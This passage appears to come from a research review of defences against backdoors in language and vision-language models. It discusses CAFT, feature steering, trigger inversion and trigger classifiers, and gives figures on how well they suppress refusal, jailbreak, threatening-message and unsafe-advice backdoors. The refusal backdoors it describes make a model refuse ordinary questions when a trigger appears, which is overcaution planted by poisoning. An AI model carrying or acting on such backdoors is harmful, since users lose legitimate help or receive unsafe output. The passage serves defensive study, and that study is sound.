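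The developer who downloaded a finished model can't use DiSP as it stands, because DiSP needs the poisoned training set. Her own images contain no triggers, so training on new answers to questions about them wouldn't teach the model to ignore a trigger. If she could reconstruct the trigger by inversion, she could add it to her images to create the training examples she needs. Nobody has tested this combination on a refusal backdoor.

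### Are refusal backdoors harder to suppress?

Mahmoud and colleagues report that refusal backdoors in text-only models are harder to suppress than most of the others they tested. They identified five internal features in Qwen3-8B that several kinds of backdoor share. They then tried to prevent new backdoors by using concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which suppresses the directions of those features during training. The defender has to control the fine-tuning but doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

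CAFT worked well against most targets. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 95.0% to 3.0%, of one that printed a threatening message from 100.0% to 0.0%, of one that gave unsafe advice from 89.0% to 2.0%, and of one that misjudged the sentiment of a text from 100.0% to 8.6%. It worked less well against refusal backdoors, and it also reduced unsafe advice in Gemma-3-4B only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

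Mahmoud and colleagues also say that refusal backdoors resist steering (suppressing a feature in a trained model while it runs), but their results give this claim less support. The table shows how much, in percent, suppressing each of the five features reduced the success of six backdoors in Qwen3-8B.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
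| Jailbreak | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Threatening message | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Unsafe advice | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Suppressing one feature, F25828, eliminates the refusal backdoor. Averaged over the five features, suppression reduces refusals by 48%, about the same as for unsafe advice (49%) and much more than for either sentiment backdoor (20% and 16%). The refusal backdoor is harder to suppress than the jailbreak (71%) or the threatening message (62%), but the researchers chose the features partly based on those two, so the comparison favours them. The evidence that the refusal backdoor is unusually resistant therefore comes mainly from CAFT.

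They suggest, but have not tested, that refusal backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. If so, fine-tuning would need to add little to create the backdoor, and a defender couldn't block those mechanisms without also affecting legitimate refusals. The overlap would also explain why CAFT is less effective, because suppressing the five shared features leaves the rest of the refusal mechanism available, and training could still connect the trigger to it.

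Both methods have limited practical value for the developer. CAFT prevents a backdoor from forming but doesn't repair a model that has already been trained. Mahmoud and colleagues regard steering as a way to study backdoors, not yet as a defence.

They also trained a classifier on the activations of a jailbreak backdoor and used it to recognise prompts containing triggers for other backdoors. For refusal backdoors, its AUC ranged from 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.90 in Qwen3-8B, so its usefulness depends heavily on the model.

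### From text models to VLMs

A VLM contains a language model, so some of these results should carry over, especially for trigger words. Wang, Yang and colleagues implanted backdoors using text alone, and these mostly kept working when an image was present. A feature that controls refusals in a language model may well still control them in a VLM built around that model.

The match is unlikely to be exact. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* found that refusal directions computed from text alone work less well in VLMs. Applying the direction more strongly can make up for this in some models. The text-only direction made Qwen3-VL refuse 59.2% of ordinary questions about images at the lowest strength tested, and 98.1% at 1.75 times that strength. In LLaVA-1.5, no strength brought it close to the best result of the direction computed with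 an image. A defender who takes features from a text model would therefore have to find them again, or at least recalibrate them, with images in the input.

CAFT restricts what the language model can learn, but a VLM can also learn a backdoor with an image trigger in its vision encoder or projector. Suppressing features in the language model during fine-tuning might therefore move the backdoor to another component. Suppressing them while the finished model runs could still work, because the language model has to produce the apology whichever component recognises the trigger.

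Wan and colleagues' results are the closest evidence from models that process images, and they also suggest that refusals are unusually persistent. But their models generate text by diffusion, and the repairs that failed were pruning and retraining, not suppressing particular features. The two studies may therefore have observed different effects.

Both studies checked for damage with general benchmarks, MMLU for the text models and MMMU for the VLMs. These benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether a repair had also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. A developer who repairs a refusal backdoor should also test the model on harmful requests before and after the repair.
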